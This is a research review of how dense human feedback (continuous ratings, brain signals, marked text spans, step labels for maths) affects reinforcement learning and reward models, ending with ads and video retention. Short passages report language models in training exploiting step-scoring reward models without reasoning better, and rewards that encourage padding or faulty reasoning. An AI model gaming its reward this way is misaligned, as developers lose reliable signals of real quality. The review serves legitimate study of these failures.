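Most earlier studies of real-time feedback had fewer than ten trainers, often including the researchers. For *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 adults with no training in the tasks or the learning method. Each person watched an agent play and hovered a mouse over a scale to rate how well it was doing. Like a dial, this method produced a rating at every step, so trainers didn't have to decide when to click.

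The agents learned three tasks. One was a version of the bowling game. In another, the agent had 15 seconds to find a treasure in a maze it could only partly see. The third was hide-and-seek in a similar maze, against an opponent that ran away when the agent came near. People rated each agent for ten minutes while a second model learned to predict their ratings. The model's predictions then replaced the human ratings for another ten minutes of training.

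Zhang and colleagues used the simplest possible correction for reaction lag. They shifted all ratings back by two seconds in bowling and one second in the search tasks, having tried out the delays on themselves. They then added each rating to the game's own reward:

total reward at a step = person's rating + game's reward

In the search tasks, the game gave 10 points for success and took off 1 point for every step. A follow-up study, *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025), reports that the ratings ran from −1 to 1. Even a perfect rating would therefore only cancel the penalty for another step, so the agent couldn't raise its total by wandering around for approval. In bowling, the number of rolls was fixed. These limits may explain why adding up the ratings didn't cause the trouble that Ho and colleagues found. The trial is therefore little evidence that summing ratings is safe in tasks without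 a similar penalty.

In the two search tasks, the ratings raised the success rate by up to 30 percentage points compared with the same learning method using only the game's reward. The agents with human trainers also matched the other agents' performance in half the time. In bowling, the ratings made hardly any difference, although a small benefit would have been hard to detect because the researchers tested each bowling agent on only one game at a time, compared with 100 attempts in the search tasks.

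The tasks probably differ because a bowling agent gets a score after every roll, while an agent in a maze learns little from the game until it happens to find the treasure. People can tell much sooner whether it is searching sensibly. After two minutes of ratings, agents trained by people were exploring the maze more efficiently than agents trained without them. This advantage later disappeared as the other agents learned to explore too. Dense human ratings seem most useful here for getting the agent through a period when it would otherwise have almost nothing to learn from.

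Some people were much better trainers than others. Before the trial, everyone took six short tests of skills such as reaction speed and mentally rotating objects. The 15 people with the highest scores trained better agents than the group as a whole, and spatial reasoning scores best predicted how well a person's agent would do. In hide-and-seek, people with faster reflexes also trained better agents. Zhang and colleagues think this was because faster people's ratings lined up better with what the agent was doing. If so, measuring each trainer's delay, as the laughter researchers did with their annotators, might help slower people train better agents even if their judgment stayed the same.

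Zhang and colleagues also compared GUIDE with an improved version of Deep TAMER that used occasional positive or negative ratings. Averaged over all 50 people, GUIDE's success rate was up to 40 points higher in the search tasks. We can't tell how much of this difference came from denser feedback, because GUIDE's agents also received the game's reward and learned to plan for later rewards, while the Deep TAMER agents learned only to get a high rating for their current action.

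### Standards that shift during training

After the person stops rating, the agent learns only from a model of their ratings, so it matters whether those ratings were consistent. Ji and Chen used image-recognition software to find moments in the GUIDE trial when an agent was doing nearly the same thing, and found that the same person had often given those moments very different scores. This inconsistency was clearer in the search tasks than in bowling.

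Ji and Chen think people raise their standards as the agent improves. Someone might reward an agent for exploring at first, then mark it down for the same behavior once they expect it to head for the treasure. This fits the experiments with virtual dogs, but lapses of attention could also explain, wholly or partly, why similar behavior gets scattered scores. A distracted trainer may leave the mouse where it was, and the scale, like a dial, will keep recording an old opinion.

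Their solution is to compare only moments that are close together. The program takes ten consecutive ratings, which cover about five seconds, and compares every pair. Ten ratings make

10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs

The program marks the moment with the higher rating as preferred. If the two ratings differ by less than 5 percent of the full range, or 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, it counts them as equal. It then moves forward by one rating and repeats the process. After making the comparisons, it uses the Bradley–Terry formula to train a reward model on them.

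An example shows why this could help. Suppose a trainer first gives 0.2 to an agent that stands still and 0.6 to one that explores. Later, the trainer gives −0.1 for exploring and 0.3 for heading toward the treasure.

| Behavior | Early rating | Late rating | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 0.2 | none | 0.2 |
| Exploring | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.25 |
| Heading for the treasure | none | 0.3 | 0.3 |

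A model that learns the average ratings will predict nearly the same rating for all three behaviors. But within each period the ratings differ by 0.4, so comparing pairs of moments from the same period clearly ranks exploring above standing still and heading for the treasure above exploring. The trainer's standards cancel out because they were about the same for both moments in each pair.

Emotion researchers similarly recommend keeping the changes in a trace and discarding the levels. Ji and Chen tested whether this produces a better agent. They took the agents that people had trained in the GUIDE trial and trained them further without people, for 15 minutes in bowling and 50 minutes in each search task. Some agents learned from a model of the original scores and others from a model of the comparisons.

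With ratings from the 15 people who scored highest on the cognitive tests, comparisons did better in all three tasks. Both parts of the method seemed to matter, since performance fell when Ji and Chen compared moments from the whole session and when they treated every tiny difference as a preference. The first result supports the idea that people's standards shift, because comparisons across the session should do less harm if standards stay the same.

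With ratings from all 50 people, the comparisons did slightly worse than the original scores in the treasure hunt. Comparing nearby moments can correct for a gradual change in standards, but it can't fix ratings that are careless from one second to the next, and it may make some of them more harmful. If a trainer stops paying attention and the mouse stays still, the program records every moment in those five seconds as equally good, even though the trainer hasn't judged them.

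The comparisons also reuse the same ten ratings, so they don't amount to 45 new human judgments every five seconds. Because the windows overlap, most pairs appear more than once. Two neighboring ratings can appear together in nine windows, while ratings nine places apart share only one. The method therefore gives the most weight to moments very close together, where the agent has had the least time to do anything different.

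### Letting fifty reward models vote

Ji and Chen got their best results by pooling the raters. They first trained a separate reward model on each person's comparisons. Each of the 50 models then voted on which of two nearby moments was better, with half a vote for each moment if the model rated them about equally. If 30 models preferred the first moment, ten preferred the second and ten had no preference, the pooled judgment was

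(30 + 10 × 0.5) / 50 = 0.7

in favor of the first. A final reward model learned from these pooled judgments.

In both search tasks, agents trained with the final model beat agents trained with a reward that experts designed by hand. The expert reward gave points for exploring new areas and, once the target was in view, for getting closer to it. The GUIDE researchers had treated this kind of reward as an upper limit on what human ratings could achieve. Ji and Chen had no hand-designed reward for bowling, but voting did better than GUIDE's original method in that task.

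Agents did worse when Ji and Chen recorded only which moment had won and not the size of the majority, because a vote of 26 to 24 then counted as much as a unanimous one. In bowling, training a single reward model on everyone's data worked better than voting, but not in the search tasks. In the pooled data, one person's early ratings can conflict with another's late ones. Training the models separately lets each learn from one person's ratings before the program combines them.

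Voting seems more likely to have worked because people made different mistakes, which partly canceled out, than because the best trainers outvoted the rest. The 15 people with the lowest cognitive scores made up 30 percent of the group, and their models contributed between 29 and 30 percent of the winning votes in each task, so their models voted with the majority almost as often as everyone else's.

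It should have helped that each person trained their own agent, so nobody could follow anyone else's ratings.

The improvement also took much more human time. One person rated a treasure-hunting agent for ten minutes, but the pooled model used ten minutes from each of 50 people, more than eight hours in total. An expert might be able to design a good reward for a maze in less time. Pooling is more attractive when nobody knows how to write down the goal, or when developers can use the resulting reward model to train many agents.

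### Whether the density caused the gain

Neither trial had the same people judge whole episodes. Zhang and colleagues showed that agents learned faster with dense ratings and a game reward than with the game reward alone. The ratings could have helped because they were dense, or because they contained useful information that people could have given in another form. Ji and Chen used the same dense ratings in every version of their method, so they tested how to interpret the ratings, not how many to collect.

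The missing experiment, which would compare continuous rating with one score per treasure hunt, would be fairly easy to run. A hunt lasts at most 15 seconds, so a trainer could watch and score at least 40 in ten minutes. Continuous rating would produce about 1,200 ratings in the same time, at the rate of two a second in Ji and Chen's data. Comparable agents would then learn from one set or the other, using the same algorithm and game reward.

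It isn't obvious whether the 1,200 ratings or a single score for the whole hunt would work better. The ratings could show the agent where it went wrong, but many would repeat the one before or arrive at the wrong moment. A person scoring the whole hunt would know how it ended and could give credit for a sensible search that just missed the treasure. Agents in these mazes learned well from the frequent, accurate points of the hand-designed reward, which is some evidence for dense feedback, but people can't give points as quickly or consistently as software can.

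The best length may be somewhere in between. The 2021 survey describes a 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues in which people compared pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and rated as little as 1 percent of what the agent did. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports a study in which people rated clips of simulated robots. The researchers limited the clips to 200 steps because 50 steps were too few to judge the behavior, while much longer clips tend to be harder for reward-learning methods to use. They didn't compare the final agents across several clip lengths, so the study doesn't show whether 200 steps is the best length.

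### Reading feedback from faces and brains

Continuous rating takes attention, so some researchers are trying to detect people's reactions without asking for ratings. *Why the face?* (2025) explores using bystanders' reactions to detect a robot's errors. Other groups use electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. When people notice a mistake, their brains produce a characteristic response that software can try to recognize.

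*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) turned decoded brain signals into frequent rewards for a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and move it around obstacles. The arm learned significantly better than with an infrequent task reward, and about as well as with a frequent programmed reward. The result resembles GUIDE's. In both studies the infrequent reward came from the task rather than from people judging whole attempts, so neither compares frequent with infrequent human feedback.

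A related study, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025), varied the weight given to the brain signals. Of the three weights tested (0.1, 0.4 and 0.7), the highest produced the fastest learning and the best final performance. An even higher weight might have worked better, since the study tested none above 0.7. The researchers caution that the right weight may depend on the task and on how reliably the software decodes the signals.

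Error signals from EEG are usually binary, so they don't show how bad a mistake was. Another group hopes to get finer ratings from functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which uses light to measure changes in blood flow near the surface of the brain. *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (2025) suggests that these signals can be matched to how well an agent is performing, and *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) calls this mapping a first step toward training agents with the signals. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) uses a limited set of recorded signals to guide a robot's learning. But blood flow takes several seconds to respond to brain activity, so fNIRS is likely to make reaction lag worse.

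Passive signals could avoid one drawback of dial testing, since Maier's students remembered less of a heated debate when they had to rate it. But researchers who rely on passive signals can't tell people what to judge. A trainer who rates by hovering a mouse can ignore a clumsy movement that doesn't affect the task, while a brain signal may still register surprise at it. As with the facial data from television viewers, researchers would probably still need some deliberate ratings from each task to interpret the passive signals.

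## Trials of marked passages and graded steps

In the trials with AI agents, the same people never also judged whole attempts, so the trials did not show whether the density of the ratings helped. Researchers who train language models have come closer to a direct comparison, because annotators can mark the errors in some answers and choose between others as a whole. The annotators also judge finished text, so reaction lag is not a problem.

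### A separate reward for each kind of error

Wu and colleagues ran an early trial in 2023 with T5-large, a small language model that answered ambiguous factual questions from Wikipedia passages. They first trained it on 1,000 human-written answers. Annotators then marked the errors in its answers to 2,853 more questions. In a separate task, the same group of annotators chose between whole answers. The researchers then trained one version of the model on each kind of feedback.

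The marked errors went into three reward models: one for irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent parts of sentences, one for inaccurate sentences, and one for the completeness of the whole answer. While the language model trains, each token it writes earns

reward = Σ *w*ₖ*R*ₖ − β log(*p* / *p*₀)

The sum covers every reward model *k* that has a segment ending at that token, so most tokens get nothing from it. *R*ₖ is the score for the segment, and *w*ₖ is the weight the developer gives to that kind of error. The last term penalizes drift from the original model, which keeps the text fluent. *p* is the probability the model now gives to the token, *p*₀ is the probability it gave before this training, and β sets the size of the penalty.

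The relevance and accuracy models score a segment +1 if they detect no error and −1 if they detect one. Wu and colleagues gave relevance a weight of 0.3, accuracy 0.5 and completeness 0.3. In the example about boiling water, the false sentence is relevant, so its reward is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, while the true one's is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. With β at 0.3, choosing a token that training has made twice as likely lowers the reward by 0.3 × log 2, or about 0.21.

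Adding up these rewards could encourage padding, since every extra sentence that is relevant and true adds another 0.8. The relevance model seems to have prevented this. When the researchers removed it, answers became 76 percent longer and the language model copied large amounts of text from the passages. Doubling the relevance weight from 0.2 to 0.4 shortened the answers by almost a third but made them less accurate and less complete. The marks don't determine how much detail to give up for relevance, so the developer still has to decide what makes a good answer overall.

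| Training | Parts of sentences with no relevance error | Sentences with no factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written answers only | 51.3% | 74.9% |
| Plus choices between whole answers | 48.2% | 78.1% |
| Plus marked errors | 51.3% | 81.6% |

These figures come from the reward models trained on the marks, so they favor the version of the language model also trained on them. However, annotators who marked errors in 200 test answers found the same pattern. Training on whole-answer choices reduced factual errors but made the answers more repetitive or less relevant than before. In direct comparisons, the version trained on marks was more complete in 19.5 percent of cases and less complete in 9.5 percent.

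The annotators also said which answer was better overall. Of the 200 questions, they preferred the version trained on marks for 61 (30.5 percent) and the version trained on choices for 49 (24.5 percent), and called the other 90 (45 percent) ties. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time. The result is still respectable, because the version trained on choices had learned from exactly this kind of overall preference. But the trial gives much stronger evidence that training on marked errors reduces those errors than that it produces answers people prefer.

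Besides giving denser feedback, annotators who marked errors had to look for particular faults, while those who chose between answers could weigh faults however they liked. The specific questions might have helped even without the marks. The reward model for overall preference predicted people's choices only 57.2 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The completeness model, which also compared whole answers, was right 70.9 percent of the time. That comparison isn't quite fair, because a program had derived the completeness pairs from annotators' corrections, which probably made them more consistent. To separate the effect of specific questions from that of denser feedback, the researchers would have needed another version trained on one whole-answer score for each kind of error.

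Wu and colleagues' other experiment does isolate feedback density, though without new human labels. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to avoid toxic text, using scores from Perspective, a program that rates the toxicity of text. One version got a single score at the end, while the other got a reward after each sentence equal to the drop in toxicity since the previous sentence. These rewards add up to the starting toxicity minus the final toxicity, so both versions had the same training goal.

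The sentence rewards worked better than the single score. They reduced toxicity from 0.192 to 0.081, while the single score reduced it to 0.130, and they also produced more fluent text. The outputs were at most 48 tokens long, so assigning credit across even a few sentences made a difference. This fits the theory that the same information is easier to learn from when it arrives in smaller pieces.

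Marking errors was also faster than writing an answer, taking about six minutes per question instead of about 15. Yet the version trained on marks gave more accurate and complete answers than one trained on human-written answers to all the training questions.

### Marking what to rewrite

Marks can also be used to show a model what to rewrite. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, which CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues published in December 2025, tested this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model with downloadable weights. The model wrote pairs of long answers to demanding questions about restaurant reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and AI research papers. Four annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked their reasons on a list, and chose the better answer in each pair.

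Across 277 answers, the annotators marked 1,303 passages as disliked and 145 as liked. The procedure took only 9 percent longer than the choice alone. The list of reasons came from a pilot in which three other annotators had explained their marks in their own words, so a developer without such a list would have that extra work as well.

All four annotators labeled the same 100 items. They agreed moderately on which answer was better, with a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on the exact passages and reasons was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that this doesn't mean the annotators disagreed, because nobody had asked them to mark every fault, and they might have accepted one another's complaints as reasonable. That is plausible, and the researchers could have tested it by showing each annotator the others' marks.

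The lack of a mark is only weak evidence that a sentence is good. This matters more for Wu and colleagues' method, which gives a segment +1 if nothing seems wrong with it, than for rewriting, which starts from the complaints.

The researchers had the same Llama model fix the passages marked as disliked one at a time, from left to right, so an answer with five disliked passages became a chain of six versions. They then trained the model directly on pairs of neighboring versions, counting the later one as better, without a reward model. They compared this with several other ways of making pairs.

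| Training data | Pairs | Elo, human judges | Elo, AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | none | 1383 | 1355 |
| Fully rewritten answers as examples | none | 1377 | 1353 |
| Plain choices between two answers | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original answer and its first edit | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original answer and its full rewrite | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| A sample of the stepwise edits | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
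| All stepwise edits | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

Elo ratings, which come from chess, turn wins and losses into a scale. A gap of *d* points means that the higher-rated model should win a share of comparisons equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

The 169-point lead of stepwise edits over plain choices corresponds to winning about 73 percent of the time. But the human judges made only 263 comparisons among seven models, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 4 to 247 points, or a win rate of 51 to 81 percent. The AI judge made 2,898 comparisons and found a larger, more certain difference.

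The models trained on edits were probably better, but the detailed human marks may not be the reason. In the plain-choice version, both answers were the model's ordinary attempts, so the better one could still be mediocre, whereas in the other versions the winner was a revised answer. Revision might have helped even without marks, but the researchers didn't test a version in which they only told the model to improve its answer or gave it one general comment.

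Before training on pairs, the models trained on edits were also trained on the fully rewritten answers as examples, while the plain-choice model was not. This extra training did not raise the score by itself. The model that had only this training scored 1377, slightly below the original's 1383. It might still have helped the other models learn more from the pairs, which the researchers could have checked by giving the plain-choice model the same extra training.

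Breaking each rewrite into steps made little difference. Using all the stepwise edits scored 22 points higher than using full rewrites, equivalent to winning 53 percent of comparisons, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Both approaches used the same marks, so the comparison tests how to use detailed feedback, not how much to collect. The researchers also note that an answer may not improve at every step, because a half-edited version can be inconsistent in style or purpose. One standard training method sometimes failed catastrophically on these pairs.

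The sampled edits did nearly as well as all 1,303, so CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that marking one passage per answer may be enough. But those models had also learned from answers rewritten to fix every complaint. Which passage people mark also seems to matter. Training on first edits alone used the same number of pairs and did worse, perhaps because the first complaint is usually about the opening of an answer, so the training data included few corrections to the rest.

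### Feedback on images

People can give detailed feedback on pictures by pointing to a region or by rating separate qualities, such as brightness and realism. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested ratings of separate qualities, using about 5,000 images that AI models had generated from written prompts. Nine people had rated each image from 1 to 4 for how satisfied they were with it.

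One reward model learned to predict people's overall satisfaction directly. Another predicted up to 12 separate ratings, such as whether the image was distorted or showed the objects in the prompt, and then combined them into an overall score. The direct model better predicted people's satisfaction with new images, although the researchers had expected the extra detail to help, especially when they had few examples.

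The difference mostly disappeared when people looked at the images each reward model had picked. They preferred the direct model's choice 25.6 percent of the time and the detailed model's 24.9 percent, and were unsure the rest of the time. They were unsure even more often about some of the separate qualities. Asked which of two images was funnier, they couldn't decide 98.6 percent of the time.

Asking about every quality would also have been slow. The overall comparison took 52.7 seconds on average, while the eight questions about image quality took a total of 186 seconds. In the language trials, detailed feedback added little time because people had to read the whole text anyway. Looking at an image takes much less time, so each additional question makes up a larger share of the total time.

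Collins and colleagues used AI models instead of people to produce the separate ratings for training, and the models may have rated realism or distortion differently from the human raters. The detailed reward model also combined the ratings in a simple weighted sum, which may have been too crude. So the trial is weak evidence against detailed human feedback, although it does show that developers can't assume more labels will produce a better reward model.

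A second experiment helps explain why. The researchers replaced people's satisfaction with an artificial rule that labeled an image good or bad based on whether it was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. A reward model trained on ratings of those three qualities did better than one trained on the good-or-bad label alone. Adding ratings of other qualities hardly helped, and a model trained only on the other qualities did much worse. Detailed questions help if they cover what people care about, but developers often don't know what that is. A judgment of the whole image includes everything the person noticed, though it doesn't separate the reasons.

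More recent work also marks places in the image. *ImageDoctor* (2025) describes a model that maps likely flaws, such as distorted hands or a glass with an impossible shape, and picks out the words in the prompt that the image fails to match. The researchers used it as a dense reward for an image generator and compared the results with pictures from a generator trained with PickScore, another reward model. The two rewards differed in the source of their judgments as well as in density, so better pictures wouldn't show that the maps were responsible.

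Maps may also be less useful than explanations. *RPO* (2025) had GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, write instructions for correcting flawed images, using either maps and mismatched words or written critiques from another AI model. The researchers chose the critiques for their method because they led to much better instructions, as measured by several reward models' scores for the edited images. A critique can explain that a hand has six fingers, while a map can only show that the hand is wrong. For the same reason, it may be worth collecting reasons along with the marks in span annotation.

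### Grading the steps of a solution

Mathematics allows a cleaner test because researchers can check both the answer and the reasoning. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of training on grade-school problems. They counted how often a model's final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right answer contained a reasoning mistake.

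The second measure catches solutions like one a model gave to a problem about a man who goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The problem asks how many masks he uses every two days. The model correctly calculated six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by two to get the right answer, 12. A reward for correct final answers would have reinforced that false statement.

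Models trained on complete human-written solutions got 22.3 percent of answers wrong, close to the 23.5 percent for models trained mainly on whether their final answers were right. But among solutions with right answers, 11.4 percent from the first group had faulty reasoning, compared with 19.8 percent from the second. These reasoning figures are uncertain, and they fall to 4.8 and 7.9 percent if a solution counts as faulty only when both raters object.

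This comparison tests showing people's reasoning to a model, not rating the model's own steps. To study step ratings, the researchers had annotators find the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, then trained a reward model on the results. They trained another reward model only on whether each final answer was right. Each reward model then chose one of 96 attempts at each problem as the best.

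| Reward model's training labels | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The step labels had at most a small advantage, and it disappeared when the researchers also used the reward models to train the language model. The reward model trained on final answers had apparently learned to check steps without step labels. Its predictions matched people's step labels 85 percent of the time but its own training labels only 77 percent. Uesato and colleagues think recognizing a sound step was easier to learn than working out the answer. They warn that this may be particular to mathematics, where bad reasoning rarely leads to a right answer.

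Six months later, OpenAI published *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), which used far more labels and harder problems. Its training set had about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Most of these solutions had a wrong final answer that an earlier version of the reward model had rated highly. Annotators stopped at the first mistake. Choosing from up to 1,860 attempts per problem, the finished reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2 percent of test problems, a strong result at the time. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 attempts per question, it was right 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent for a reward model trained on final answers.

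Those two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the researchers also ran a more controlled comparison. They used the large reward model trained on human step labels, in place of people, to label solutions for smaller reward models. Some of the smaller models learned where the first mistake was, while others learned only whether the solution contained a mistake anywhere. Both groups used the same solutions and the same labeling model, so their training data differed only in whether it gave the mistake's location.

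Giving the location of the mistake worked better at every training set size tested. This is the clearest evidence from these trials that denser feedback itself can help. Lightman and colleagues attribute the result to credit assignment. Most attempts at a hard problem contain a mistake somewhere, so the reward model gains little from learning only that another one failed.

The experiment used a single AI judge, which is more consistent than a group of annotators, so human labels might have shown a smaller benefit. The researchers also tested the reward models only on choosing among finished solutions, not on training the model that wrote them. Training is a harder test because it can push the model toward solutions that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

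The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Lightman and colleagues point out that in their data a small number of step labels did about as well as a large number of final-answer labels, which is roughly what the earlier study compared. The benefit of step labels became clear when they collected more of them. Their labels were also about 2.6 times as effective when they focused on convincing wrong solutions instead of choosing solutions at random.

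### Why developers moved away from human step labels

Process supervision proved difficult to use for training reasoning models, although the results of 2023 had made it look like the natural method. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts in its January 2025 report on R1, a reasoning model that it trained largely by rewarding correct final answers. It said that steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. It also said that a model in training learns to exploit the reward model, and that retraining the reward model takes extra computing. DeepSeek still found step scores useful for ranking finished answers, which is what Lightman and colleagues had tested.

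Later work has tried to address each of these problems. Developers can avoid the cost of human labels by estimating the labels instead. *MM-PRM* (2025), which trains a step-scoring model for mathematics problems with pictures, describes the usual approach. A language model continues the solution many times from a given step, and the share of continuations that reach the right answer becomes the step's score. If 12 of 16 attempts succeed from the third step but 2 of 16 succeed from the fourth, the fourth step probably contains a mistake.

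But the score measures how likely this language model is to succeed from there, not whether the step is right. A small slip may get a high score if the model usually corrects it, and a correct but unusual step may get a low score because the model usually fails from there. A person who followed the argument could tell which step was right.

As Jia and colleagues point out, a reward model can score steps without having learned from step labels, so success with one of the newer models is weak evidence for collecting dense human feedback.

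Step-scoring models also have trouble with problems unlike those they learned from. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding that existing ones typically failed on mathematics problems harder than those in the two standard collections, which the 2022 and 2023 trials used. They did worse than language models prompted to criticize each step. The paper instead uses formal logic to check steps. A formal proof names the earlier lines and the rule that justify each new line, so a computer can check it without predicting what a person would say.

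*VeriGate* (2026) reports that by May 2026, process supervision with step-scoring models had improved credit assignment and training efficiency. However, language models trained directly on the step scores could increase their reward by exploiting quirks in the scoring, without reasoning any better. The paper argues against relying on these scores as the main reward and proposes using a verifier to control when they count.

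Step scores thus seem to work best alongside a check that is harder to game. Such a check is easy to arrange for a mathematics problem with a known answer, but much harder for an essay or a piece of advice, where people's judgment of the whole may be the only other check available. Step or sentence scores therefore can't simply replace that judgment.

### Correct steps and liked moments

One big advantage of step labels over dial readings is that researchers can check whether the labels are right. Lightman and colleagues screened annotators with 30 test questions containing known mistakes, and accepted only those who agreed with the researchers at least 75 percent of the time. Uesato and colleagues accepted 21 of 91 candidates. A network can't screen a test audience this way, because a viewer who finds a scene boring hasn't made a mistake. It can check only whether viewers are paying attention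 and using the dial consistently.

This should make checkable judgments more reliable, and they generally are. Uesato and colleagues' raters agreed on the first wrong step 92 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.915, although the researchers had removed four raters who often disagreed with others on the same problems. In Wu and colleagues' trial, pairs of annotators agreed on about 92 percent of sentences when judging whether the sentence contained a factual error, and on about 83 percent of sentence parts when judging relevance, repetition and coherence. CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators barely agreed on what they disliked, partly because they had to choose exactly the same passages to count as agreeing.

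A step that can be checked in principle may still be hard to check. When Uesato and colleagues' raters judged solutions with the right final answer, they agreed 87 percent of the time on whether all the reasoning was sound, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.34. Most of these solutions were sound, so two raters who seldom objected would have agreed about 80 percent of the time by chance. The researchers think a wrong answer usually comes with an obvious mistake, while the faults behind a right answer are subtler. Step labels are most needed for these subtler faults, because a check of the final answer misses them.

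Correct steps and liked moments also add up differently. To score a whole solution, Lightman and colleagues multiply the probabilities that its steps are correct. Suppose a solution has five steps, four with a probability of 0.95 and one with a probability of 0.1. The score is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.1 ≈ 0.08

The average is 0.78, which would make the solution look good. Multiplying makes sense for a proof, because one invalid step breaks it however good the others are, but it makes little sense for a comedy, which can survive a weak joke. An annotator can also label a step without waiting to see how the solution ends because, unlike a slow set-up that a punch line makes up for, an invalid step stays invalid whatever follows.

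Many outputs, such as medical answers, combine claims that an expert can check with choices of tone and emphasis that depend on the reader. Wu and colleagues' separate reward models suit this mixture because they score facts sentence by sentence and completeness over the whole answer. The same division could apply to longer texts, with dense labels for specific errors and whole-output judgments for qualities that depend on how the parts fit together.

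Uesato and colleagues suggest that developers use feedback on outcomes when they have a reliable and complete measure of the outcome, because it takes much less labeling. Otherwise, they should use feedback on the process, which requires annotators who understand the task well enough to recognize a good step. An annotator who can't follow the mathematics will approve whatever sounds right, giving the step labels the same weakness as a dial reading.

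Even correct labels can fail to show whether a solution is making progress. Early in their project, Lightman and colleagues had annotators build solutions one step at a time by choosing among several proposed next steps. The solutions often got stuck in long runs of reasonable steps that made hardly any progress. After about 40,000 labels, the researchers abandoned this procedure and had the model write a complete solution before anyone graded the steps.

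## What happens when content or a chatbot is tuned to immediate reactions

A solution can consist of reasonable steps and still fail to solve the problem, and a commercial can amuse people for 30 seconds without selling anything. Advertisers, social media companies and chatbot developers still rely heavily on immediate reactions because these arrive quickly and in large numbers. It takes longer to find out whether someone bought the product or made a good decision, and often nobody records it. Immediate reactions may predict these outcomes fairly well at first, but stop doing so once people start producing content to get those reactions.

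### Smiles and purchases

Advertisers have been making commercials more entertaining, partly because people skip boring ones. *Why, When and How Much to Entertain Consumers in Advertisements?* (Teixeira, Picard and el Kaliouby, 2013) examined whether this helps sales, using people's webcams to track their smiles during 82 commercials for soft drinks, alcohol and sweets. Each person saw 20 of the ads in random order and could skip any of them. After each ad, they rated how likely they were to buy the brand. The final data covered 178 people. Software estimated the intensity of their smiles about 14 times a second. People rarely keep smiling once something stops being funny, so this measure returns to zero by itself, unlike a dial.

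The researchers expected entertainment to work in two ways. It could keep people watching, which would give the ad more chance to persuade them, and it could also make the ad itself more or less persuasive. Let *E* be a viewer's average smile intensity during an ad, from 0 to 1. Leaving out the other factors, the estimated model is

interest = 0.987*E*

log(purchase intent) = 0.220 × interest + 0.905*E* − 1.014*E*²

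where interest is a score that rises with the chance of watching to the end. More smiling always raises interest. But the squared term eventually outweighs the one before it, so the direct effect on purchase intent is largest at

*E* = 0.905 / (2 × 1.014) ≈ 0.45

and then shrinks. The effect through interest adds 0.220 × 0.987, or about 0.217, to the 0.905, which moves the best level up to about 0.55. An advertiser who judged ads by smiles alone would keep adding jokes after they had stopped helping sales.

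Few ads seem to have reached that point. Teixeira and colleagues say that as many as a quarter of the ads were too entertaining, but they counted an ad if even one viewer was past the peak. No ad's average smile intensity was above 0.37, so even the funniest ad could have been funnier without passing the peak for the average viewer.

The timing of smiles also mattered. More intense smiling after the brand first appeared went with higher purchase intent, with no clear peak. More intense smiling before the brand appeared didn't help, and may have slightly lowered purchase intent. (The paper's abstract reverses these two results.) The researchers think viewers who don't yet know the brand attach the good feeling to the ad rather than the brand. The difference was less clear for the total amount of smiling, which takes duration into account. By that measure, smiling before and after the brand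 appeared both helped up to a point and then hurt.

Earlier research by Teixeira found that people skip more ads when the brand appears early, so the obvious advice to show the brand early and save the best jokes for later could lose viewers. An opening joke may be worth including because it keeps people watching, even if it does nothing for the brand directly. Adding up the smiles would miss this, because a smile in the fifth second would count the same as one in the twenty-fifth.

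The study was only partly experimental. The researchers assigned ads to viewers at random, but they didn't make funnier and duller versions of the same ad. They controlled for creativity and the amount of product information, but funny ads may differ from other ads in ways the researchers didn't measure. The study also measured only what viewers said they might buy.

### Retention curves and watch time

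Online video gives its makers a record almost as detailed as a dial trace without asking anyone for a rating. A retention curve shows the share of viewers still watching at each second, and a video maker can use it much as the networks used dials to edit pilots. Adding up the curve gives the average watch time in seconds:

average watch time = *S*(1) + *S*(2) + … + *S*(*n*)

where *S*(*t*) is the share of viewers who watch second *t*. A three-minute video that everyone finishes averages 180 seconds. Suppose the maker stretches the same material to ten minutes, and the audience shrinks steadily until only 20 percent remain. On average 60 percent are watching at any moment, so the average watch time is 0.6 × 600, or 360 seconds. The padded version scores twice as high, even though most of its viewers gave up on it.

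A drop in the curve is also harder to interpret than a falling dial. People may leave because they are bored, have found the fact they wanted, or got a phone call. The audience changes as people leave, so a level curve near the end of a video may only mean that everyone who disliked it has already gone.

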